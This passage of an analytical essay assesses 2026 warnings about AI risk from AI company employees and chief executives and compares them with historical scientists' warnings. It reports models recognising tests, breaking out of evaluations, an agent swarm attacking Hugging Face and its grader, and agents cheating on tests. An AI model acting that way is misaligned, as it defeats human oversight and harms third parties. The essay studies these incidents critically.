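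OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had published his own warning a day or two before Coxon resigned. He wrote that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and that racing towards models that build improved versions of themselves was risky. He favoured voluntary steps to slow development as well as binding rules for all companies. But he also argued that making future AI safe would require more powerful AI, which is a reason to keep building. Paddo lists Pachocki among the insiders who confirmed Coxon's account, and quotes him as calling for "extreme caution". But his essay could not have been a reply to Coxon, and it does not support the charge that OpenAI's staff fail to grasp the stakes, since it suggests that Pachocki does grasp them.

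The computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by the replies than by the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he treated Hubinger's reply as a scandal in itself. The title is unfair to Hubinger, who was describing a danger rather than making a threat, but Newport's reaction is understandable, because most people would expect someone who thinks his industry has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone to leave it. Marks gave the usual explanation, that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would take the lead.

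### Tenure, shares and the press

Sceptics raised several objections to Coxon himself, starting with how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. Reports of the length differ:

| Source | Time at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Coxon, in an interview with Axios | Four months |
| The Daily Caller, as paddo cites it | Since July 2026, so just over two months at most |
| The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a reply to Coxon | Six weeks |
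| A Fortune headline | Three years |

The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) is wrong, because three years is the total for both companies. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces Bremmer's reply, which gives no source for the six weeks. Coxon's own figure is probably the best, since he would know and it fits the other details he gave. Anthropic's employees must work for six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep), and he said he left two months before that point.

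If any of the shorter figures is correct, Coxon left without Anthropic shares. He gave up shares he would have received by staying a little longer, so Axios' headline that he "gave up his equity" is imprecise. The shares might have been worth a great deal, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon could foresee this loss, and Stanciuc reports that he was leaving the industry, so his resignation is good evidence that he was sincere. He still held OpenAI shares, but they do not suggest a hidden motive, since he had also attacked OpenAI and a ban would hurt both companies.

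His short tenure may have limited how well he knew Anthropic, but colleagues who had worked there longer confirmed this part of his account. He had spent more than two years at OpenAI, but Hubinger, Marks and Benton could not confirm his charge against it because they were not in a position to know what its staff thought in 2026.

Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he had a close view of how fast they were improving but not necessarily of the safeguards. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" in future. This is a weaker criticism than his statement that neither company was acting responsibly might suggest. The two statements are consistent only if racing towards superintelligence is irresponsible however careful a company is, which seems to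 be what he meant.

The complaint about the press has the least bearing on whether Coxon was right. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to share the thread. Lambert considers this normal and thinks Coxon acted in good faith. The planning shows that Coxon wanted attention, as anyone issuing a public warning does. It would matter more if his colleagues had coordinated their replies with him, but neither writer offers evidence that they did.

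### First-hand knowledge and estimates of extinction

The employees made several kinds of claim, and they had much better grounds for some than for others.

| Claim | Grounds | Support or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Many people building AI think it could kill everyone | Conversations at work | Several Anthropic employees agree about their own company |
| Models know when people are testing them | Coxon called it "a daily fact" of the work | Other researchers can check it by experiment |
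| Models have hacked their way out of tests | Incidents at several companies | The companies disclosed them |
| Nobody can reliably align superintelligence | Hubinger and Marks work on the problem | Outsiders would notice a published solution |
| AI could kill everyone by 2030, or has a more than 10% chance of doing so within ten years | Personal judgment | Lambert thinks the chance too low to be worth discussing |

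The two forecasts in the last row also differ. Coxon wrote that extinction "could" happen by the end of the decade, without giving a probability. Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years.

Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Although the numbers are close, Hubinger was considerably more pessimistic than these researchers, because the survey's questions set no time limit and included outcomes short of extinction.

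The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro explains in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026) why such forecasts need more support than first-hand experience can give. For such a forecast to come true, dangerous capabilities would have to arrive, companies would have to deploy them, and the systems would have to defeat the safeguards and then kill everyone, all before the deadline. Each step needs its own argument, and although an employee may know a lot about the first, nobody has experience of the last.

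Small disagreements about each step can add up to a large disagreement about the result. In an invented example, someone who gives each of the four steps a 60% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened, gets a combined chance of about 13%, a little above Hubinger's minimum. Someone who gives each step 20% gets 0.16%. Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying guesses can mislead, because the uncertainties may be linked. For example, a failure that lets a system past one safeguard may also let it past others.

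Lambert disputes an early step in the argument. He accepts that AI tools speed up AI research, but thinks the companies underestimate how much limited resources and the need for human judgment will slow it down. He expects models to become superhuman at more tasks without improving at everything. He sees no proof that self-improvement would create the dangers Coxon described, but he takes seriously the risk that AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or cause a biological disaster. One of his readers replied that the Hugging Face hack had already shown a substantial loss of control without any self-improvement. The reader has a point, but the hack is better evidence that companies cannot fully control today's models than it is evidence of extinction risk.

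Insiders have a mixed record of forecasting AI progress. Lambert concedes that many of these researchers predicted it better than he did, but Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months from runaway self-improvement, which did not happen. A good record of predicting what AI can do is also only partly relevant to predicting whether it will kill people.

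Anthropic's staff are also not independent witnesses, since people who fear AI are more likely to join a company that talks about the danger. Lambert describes a "religious energy" at the leading companies, particularly Anthropic, and thinks it distorts employees' judgment. This is an outsider's impression, and he doesn't claim to have measured it. He suggests that companies unable to do enough safety research should disclose more about their models so that scientists elsewhere can study the problem. This would also make the employees' claims easier to test.

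## Warnings from the heads of AI companies

The heads of the leading AI companies have warned about AI since at least 2023. In September 2026 two of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, said progress should be slower. A worried employee can argue with management or resign, but a chief executive can delay a model, so his actions are a good test of his words. He also has more to gain or lose than an employee does. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

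### What Amodei asked for

In 2023 hundreds of researchers, investors and academics, along with the chief executives of the major AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, remarks that the world's weak efforts against pandemics and nuclear war are not a reassuring standard. The signers asked for no particular policy and promised nothing, so the companies gave up little by signing.

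For the next three years Amodei mostly asked for openness. Anthropic supported laws such as SB 53, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explained in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody could tell at the time what form the dangers would take, and that rules written too early might have burdened companies while missing the main risks.

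By June he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He did not ask anyone to slow down. He thought AI might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he didn't want policymakers to adopt them too early.

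Anthropic itself had gone a little further in a report on AI systems that help build their successors, suggesting a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* says the proposal offers few specifics beyond a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the company was right to warn but understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

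On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei asked for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, the hack of Hugging Face in July alarmed him. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

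Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier AI company would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from the government because agreements between competitors to hold back may break antitrust law. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

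He also said he had seen little sense in the pause that Elon Musk and others called for in March 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or attack computers in any serious way. Trying to make them safe, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is reasonable for research but weaker for politics. As he had complained in June, Congress can take several years to act, so lawmakers could have benefited from an earlier start.

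On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) summarises them for newsletter readers in *AI*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to improve the next one. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

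| | June 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Compulsory testing, with government power to block a release | Slower growth in capabilities | Legal limits on training and on using new models to build their successors |
| Who would have to act | Congress | AI companies, with help from governments | Congress |
| What Anthropic offered by itself | Money to promote its proposed laws | Evaluators with employee-like access | A 14-day waiting period and a delay in training its next model |

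In less than six months, Amodei went from wanting checks on models before release to wanting limits on how fast companies build them. Both reasons he gave in September date from the summer, so the change does not suggest he was hiding his views in June. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

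### Altman's reply

Altman answered the September essay on the day it appeared. Constantin reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that Altman agreed about the need to pace frontier AI development, and wrote that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk, who competes with both men, posted "Dario is right". According to Parekh, Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the main dissenter among industry leaders.

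Altman replied more fully on 14 September. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. It had begun to write safety cases, documents arguing that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expected to increase capabilities significantly. Altman explained that the industry's older safety policies had focused on finished models and neglected what happens during development (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*).

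Altman sounded more willing than Amodei to act alone, but the two were talking about different things. A company can write a safety case on its own, whereas an agreement to limit progress takes at least two companies. Altman was vague about speed. ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) quotes him as writing that pacing did not mean stopping, "But it should be slower than it otherwise could be." Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI is going slower than it could, because they do not know how fast it could go.

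By October the differences between the two companies were clearer. In *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Altman thought AI's benefits justified some harm, and that OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about regulation. Altman's view is consistent with his September posts, since people also accept some harm from cars and medicines, but it leaves open how much harm is acceptable and who should decide.

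### What the companies did

Anthropic carried out the first of Amodei's three steps. It promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI models. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, the kind of acceleration Anthropic had just called dangerous.

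Besides inspection, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it got better at detecting misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers.

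Anthropic also adopted its own version of the waiting period, under which it would not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommended, and presents this as a sign of pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. Amodei called the period an experiment and said it might grow. He can consistently support a rule for every company without following all of it alone. Still, 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period he thought suitable for a law, which shows how much delay Anthropic was willing to accept when other companies did not have to wait.

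The six-week delay looks like a bigger sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, but it makes the delay harder to count as a statement against interest.

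Anthropic kept preparing to go public and filed its prospectus in October, a month after Amodei called for a slowdown. Its shares began trading in November at an offer price of $83. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". This is a fair point about priorities, since the listing gave Anthropic many new owners who expect it to grow.

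In his defence, Amodei argues for what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company at the front of the field pressures others into copying its safety practices because good researchers and customers prefer such a company. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some of them think it has done more to speed up the field than to spread safety practices. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

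OpenAI's record is mixed too. It paused some of its work in 2026 and shelved a model, and both decisions slowed it down. But the summer pause came after its models had broken out of a test, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do without an embarrassing incident. Amodei stressed that no incident had caused Anthropic's delay. OpenAI had also started training a significantly more powerful model two weeks before Altman agreed that the industry should slow down. Both companies continued to release new models that year.

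Umoh (2026) writes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that a warning must eventually lead a company to act differently. By the end of November both companies had done so, though neither had given up its place in the race.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) reasons that companies hoping for trillion-dollar valuations must appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history. He argues that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation, and that AI capable of that could surely deal with office email. He accepts that the risks can be real.

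This claim is about the effect of the warnings, so proof that Amodei is sincere would not refute it. The evidence on the effect is mixed. Anthropic's shares rose in November, but Lennard, a critic of the companies, notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. Amodei also described agents that ignored their instructions and tried to cheat on their tests, which would worry a business looking for a reliable assistant. His main example came from a competitor, however, so a customer might conclude that Anthropic's models were the safer choice, although he said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

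Amodei had written in June that people in the industry often said AI needed "better marketing". He disagreed, arguing that the public worried about AI because its risks were real. If his account was accurate, many of his colleagues thought that talking about danger was bad for business.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes a stronger charge, that the companies invented or exaggerated the danger on purpose. He begins with experts who do not work for them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted the field to prioritize safety research more. He also cites Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award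 with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun and has campaigned about the danger since 2023. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so owning such a company does not always lead people to warn about the danger.

The survey shows that the worry is common outside the companies. Alexander gives no separate figures for company staff, so the survey does not support his claim that outsiders are just as worried as insiders. He is also wrong to write that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, since Hinton worked for Google until 2023.

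As his second body of evidence, Alexander says that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He writes that in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long discussion of how to deal with the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared a race between AI developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate, which is close to what he proposed nine years later.

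Amodei voiced this fear before his company existed, which is strong evidence that he did not invent it to raise the company's value. Paul Berg similarly worried about recombinant DNA before there was anything to patent. The early date of Amodei's concern is weaker evidence about the timing and emphasis of what he says now, which commercial interests could still influence, and it has no bearing on whether he is right.

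Most of the survey's respondents had no company to promote, so its results are relevant to whether the warnings are true as well as to why company heads made them. But the respondents' estimates go beyond their expertise, as the employees' forecasts of extinction did.

### Whether they distract from present harms

Lennard argues that the executives' beliefs do not matter. She calls talk of extinction "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI, such as those from data centres and military uses. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. Aronoff (2026) adds in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate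 their companies.

Amodei has not ignored present harms. Much of his June essay was about job losses, and he also wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. His comments on data centres, though, give some support to Lennard's criticism. He promised that Anthropic would cover increases in electricity prices, but he described public hostility to data centres as largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties". People who live near them may have more direct complaints, such as pollution.

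Lennard and Aronoff also assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to others or to regulation. That can happen, since newspapers and legislatures have limited time, but in September 2026 the warnings seem to have drawn attention to regulation. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, citing the chief executives when he called for decisive action to slow development. Part of the complaint still holds, because that action would not necessarily help people living beside data centres.

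Lennard's objection is about priorities, so it could be correct even if AI might kill everyone. It gives no reason to think that AI will not. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near 10%, neither that risk nor present harms would justify ignoring the other.

### Whether the rules would favour Anthropic

Dave Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, grants that Amodei believes what he writes but objects to his proposals, which he says "all benefit Anthropic". Under them, Karpf argues, the government would make every competitor adopt the kind of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, while Anthropic could revise its own promises whenever they got in the way. Karpf would rather see regulators use the powers they have, and cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

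Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, under threat of heavy fines. He imagines an evaluator at Anthropic who has the same skills as the people at the next desk but earns a fifth of their pay. He thinks that person will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also quotes another writer's complaint that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

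The November essay answers some of this criticism. Under Amodei's proposed law, companies would have to admit evaluators, and the government or licensed testers could block a model. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare small start-ups, as the heaviest duties in SB 53 do. He also wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company trying to capture its regulators would more likely ask Congress to override the states. Karpf was already wrong in September when he said that Amodei wanted to trust the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had asked three months earlier for the government to have the power to block releases.

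Part of Karpf's criticism still holds. A limit on speed tends to keep competitors in their current order, and Karpf considered Anthropic to be winning. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he wants tighter export controls that would hold back Chinese competitors. But a waiting period would do the most harm to the company whose new models would speed up its research most, and that may well be Anthropic. Who benefited would depend on how Congress wrote the details.

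A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make the public safer. Karpf's point that the proposals suit Anthropic is therefore a reason to examine them closely, but it is weak evidence about whether they would work. His argument about the evaluators' pay and independence is more serious, because it would apply even if Amodei had no financial interest.

### Politicians, protesters and courts

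President Trump opposed a slowdown from the start. On 13 September he told reporters that he would not play down the concerns, but again described AI as a race that the United States was leading. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive of the danger but more suspicious of the companies. He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it thoughtfully, but that so many AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". This was again the charge of regulatory capture, though Vance's government could write the rules itself rather than accept the companies' version.

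The administration later accepted some oversight. In his November essay, Amodei cited a White House accord on superintelligence that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither the accord nor the hotline limits the speed of development.

Others believed the warning but distrusted the people giving it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics largely agreed with Amodei about the danger but rejected his claim that a careful company should stay at the frontier.

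The statements also led to a lawsuit in September, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built from the leaders' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Amodei clearly foresaw this kind of risk, because he asked for the waiver in the same essay. His willingness to expose Anthropic to it makes his call for coordination somewhat more credible than a warning that carried no risk.

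A lawsuit in November cited the leaders' warnings about the danger. People who see the warnings as advertising tend to overlook this legal risk. A chief executive who has said publicly that his product could cause a catastrophe will find it hard to argue in court, after an accident, that his company could not have known.

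## What the earlier cases show and where frontier AI differs

The table compares the twelve main cases, from Rotblat's departure in 1944 to the appeals of AI company heads in 2026. Two fit the definition of a builder's warning poorly, because Rotblat left without telling the public or most of his colleagues why, and the flu researchers paused only when others became alarmed.

| Who warned | Channel | Request | Who could grant it | Cost or gain to the warners | Main charge against them | Outcome |
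|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | None; he left quietly | None | Nobody | Suspicion of spying; a Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 | Spying | No effect on the bomb |
| Franck committee, 1945 | Secret memorandum | A demonstration, then international control | The President | No known penalty; later credit for foresight | Ignoring the lives the bomb would save | Officials rejected it |
| Szilard and 69 others, 1945 | Secret petition | No atomic attack unless Japan refused published terms | The President | Army surveillance; trouble with clearances | Endangering security | Truman never saw it |
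| Atomic scientists, 1945–47 | Press, lobbying, testimony | Civilian control at home, international control abroad | Congress and the great powers | Prestige, then loyalty investigations | Political naivety | Civilian control, but no treaty |
| Wiener, 1947 | Open letter | That scientists consider who receives their work | Each scientist | One paper withheld; publicity | An empty gesture | Missile work continued |
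| Oppenheimer's committee, 1949 | Secret official advice | No hydrogen bomb | The President | Oppenheimer lost his clearance; others kept their posts | Bad judgment, even disloyalty | Truman went ahead |
| Berg and ten others, 1974 | Letter in journals | A halt to two kinds of experiment | Laboratories and funders | Delayed research; fame | Alarmism; shutting out the public | The moratorium held and rules followed |
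| Parnas, 1985 | Resignation and essays | No reliance on a missile shield | The President and Congress | Lost fees; an award | Judging too soon | No shield, mostly for other reasons |
| 39 flu researchers, 2012 | Letter in journals | Time for governments to respond | Laboratories and funders | Delayed research | Having created the danger | A pause of a year, then new rules |
| 38 mirror-life scientists, 2024 | Article in *Science* | No mirror bacteria | Laboratories, funders, governments | Some gave up research; some founded a nonprofit | Premature limits | No known attempt, and no binding ban |
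| AI company employees, 2023–26 | Open letters, posts, resignations | Protection for critics; tools for pacing; from Coxon, perhaps a ban | Companies and governments | From almost nothing to unvested shares | Forecasts beyond their knowledge | Some legal protection, but no agreed slowdown |
| Amodei and Altman, 2026 | Essays and posts | Pacing; from Amodei, legal limits | Congress, rivals, themselves | Lawsuits; influence over the rules | Advertising and regulatory capture | Some voluntary delays and inspection |

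Four rules seem to follow from these cases. All have exceptions, and some of the exceptions are more useful than the rule.

### Believed on facts, resisted on policy

Officials mostly believed builders about what a technology could do but resisted their advice on how to use it. Arthur Compton and the Scientific Panel did not dispute the Franck Report's physics, but the Interim Committee kept to its plan for a surprise attack. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee judged that the hydrogen bomb would probably work but advised against developing it, and Truman ordered the work to continue.

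The rule fails for forecasts that mix science with politics. The atomic scientists expected a Soviet bomb within a few years, but Truman preferred Groves's guess of twenty years. The rule is nearly reversed for recombinant DNA. An NIH committee adopted the scientists' policy the day after the Asilomar conference, although the scientists admitted that nobody had demonstrated any danger.

The rule may have more to do with bombs than with the people who build them, because a successful test settles whether a bomb works. AI companies can also show what their current models do, and OpenAI itself disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. But the most serious warnings are about models that nobody has built, so a large part of the dispute over AI is about the technical claim itself.

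### When warnings changed what people did

Warnings changed conduct mainly where the builders controlled the work or could appeal to a legislature. Berg, his colleagues and the mirror-life scientists could stop their own experiments. The atomic scientists did not control the bomb after the war, but Congress listened to them, and they helped defeat the May-Johnson bill. In the summer of 1945, the Chicago scientists could neither control the bomb's use nor appeal to Congress.

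Rotblat and Wiener controlled their own work, but that achieved little because other people could do it instead. A sympathetic legislator isn't enough either. In August 2026, Gottheimer endorsed the AI employees' statement and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026), but he was one member of the House. Senator Kennedy had far more seniority in the 1970s, but his bill on recombinant DNA never became law.

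Presidents acted on builders' warnings without pressure from Congress when the builders wanted more of the technology. Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* describes the Einstein letter of 1939 as encouragement to develop nuclear weapons before Germany did, and Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee. In 1949 Lawrence and Teller warned that the Soviet Union might get the hydrogen bomb first, and Truman gave them the programme they wanted. Oppenheimer's committee, which had better official access, asked for restraint and lost. Amodei now asks for both limits on AI companies and tighter export controls against China. If the nuclear cases are any guide, the export controls will be easier to get.

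### Personal cost and influence

Builders who suffered personally for objecting seldom gained influence over the decision. Groves tried to build a case against Szilard, and Rotblat left Los Alamos under suspicion, but neither scientist changed how the United States used the bomb. This is partly because the usual sacrifice is to resign, and people who resign lose their access. Those with the most influence, such as chief executives, can usually speak at little personal risk.

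Parnas and Coxon are partial exceptions, since both attracted far more attention by leaving than they would have by staying. But neither got what he asked for. The missile-defence office took up the recommendations of the panel members who had stayed.

Berg is a better exception. He shelved an experiment in 1971, lost his lead in gene cloning, and three years later persuaded his whole field to hold back. Grace notes that his 1971 decision was well known. It probably helped convince colleagues that he was willing to make the sacrifice he was asking of them, although his scientific standing and his post as head of the Academy's committee mattered too.

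### Reception and accuracy

How people received a warning was a poor guide to whether it was right. Officials set aside the Franck Report, which correctly predicted that secrecy would not last long. The recombinant DNA warning led to a moratorium, federal guidelines and Senate hearings, but its main fear was mistaken. Two of its organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), conceded in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the overwhelming view was now that those who had seen no risk at all were correct. They still thought scientists had benefited from speaking out, because the country avoided restrictive legislation and officials were willing to relax strict rules as knowledge grew.

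These cases don't show that an ignored warning is likely to be right. The judgment of critics who knew the particular hazard was more informative than praise or ridicule. Ephraim Anderson, who had spent his career on infectious bacteria, thought the Asilomar participants were naive, and his evidence that the standard laboratory strain was fairly safe held up. By contrast, when David Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists about mirror life, they could not reassure him, which is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

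Builders also seem to judge other people's work more severely than their own. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports Berg's observation that scientists at the conference acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. Ron Fouchier's very low estimate of the risk from his own flu laboratory fits the same pattern, as does Amodei's September essay, in which the main example of danger was an attack by OpenAI's agents. A builder who criticises his own laboratory, as Evan Hubinger did when he admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, is therefore more credible than one who criticises a competitor's.

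### A biased sample

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. When officials quietly accept a warning, there is little to write about afterwards, so the record probably exaggerates how often builders met resistance. It probably also exaggerates how often they were right, because people forget false alarms that nobody acted on. Few people would know of the two Purdue chemists' 1992 letter about mirror life if the subject had not returned in 2024. The record also omits builders who saw a danger but said nothing.

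The twelve cases are not independent either. Szilard took part in three of them, and two of the mirror-life signers had been critics in the flu dispute. Later groups also learn from earlier ones. *Trust in Science*, a study of the proposed ban on editing heritable human genes, points out that some leaders of the 1970s moratorium took part in the new debate, and that Asilomar is a powerful precedent because many people regard it as a success. Nearly all the cases are American. Two or three exceptions among so few related cases are enough to make any of the four rules doubtful.

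### Founders and shareholders in place of salaried scientists

The Met Lab physicists drew salaries from a government project and owned no part of it. Guggenheim (2026) writes in *AI & Tech Brief* that the OpenAI and Anthropic employees looking for ways to give money away include many "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires".

Owning shares in an AI company makes a person's call for a slowdown more credible if a slowdown would reduce the shares' value, and less credible if talk of danger increases it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so ownership mostly makes the warnings harder to interpret. It is a clearer reason to distrust the proposed remedies. A founder has an incentive to prefer rules that his own company can tolerate, whereas no Met Lab physicist stood to win customers through international control.

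The contrast with biology is weaker, because Stanford was seeking its patent on gene cloning during the moratorium. By 1995 Berg and Singer saw reason to think that new ties between universities and industry threatened the openness and trust that research depends on.

Warnings about AI are also harder to act on than those from the Met Lab because so many people outside the companies have money in AI, whereas nobody's pension depended on the Met Lab. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on hopes for AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is tied to those shares. A politician who slowed AI could therefore shrink voters' savings.

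Founders have power as well as wealth. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misleading AI policy, but she accepts one of them. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. In both cases, she writes, politicians and the public worry about leaving so much to one person. The comparison is partly fair, but a chief executive controls less than a president does. If Amodei holds back a model, a competitor may release a similar one within months.

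### Public warnings in place of secret memoranda

Officials could suppress the Szilard petition by putting it in a secret file, but nobody could have done that with Coxon's posts, which were public. Public warnings about AI are much easier to act on because legislators, judges and outside researchers can read them and respond.

Because AI developers' warnings are public, they are also weaker evidence of sincerity. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry. He may be wrong, but nobody could have made the same complaint about a numbered memorandum that Franck's committee wrote for a handful of officials.

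Companies' conduct out of public view is a better test, and some of their lobbying is visible. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores complained that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do "the very opposite". His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a policy of publicly reporting serious incidents. These voluntary safeguards may be worthwhile, but they do not answer Bores's complaint that OpenAI resisted compulsory ones.

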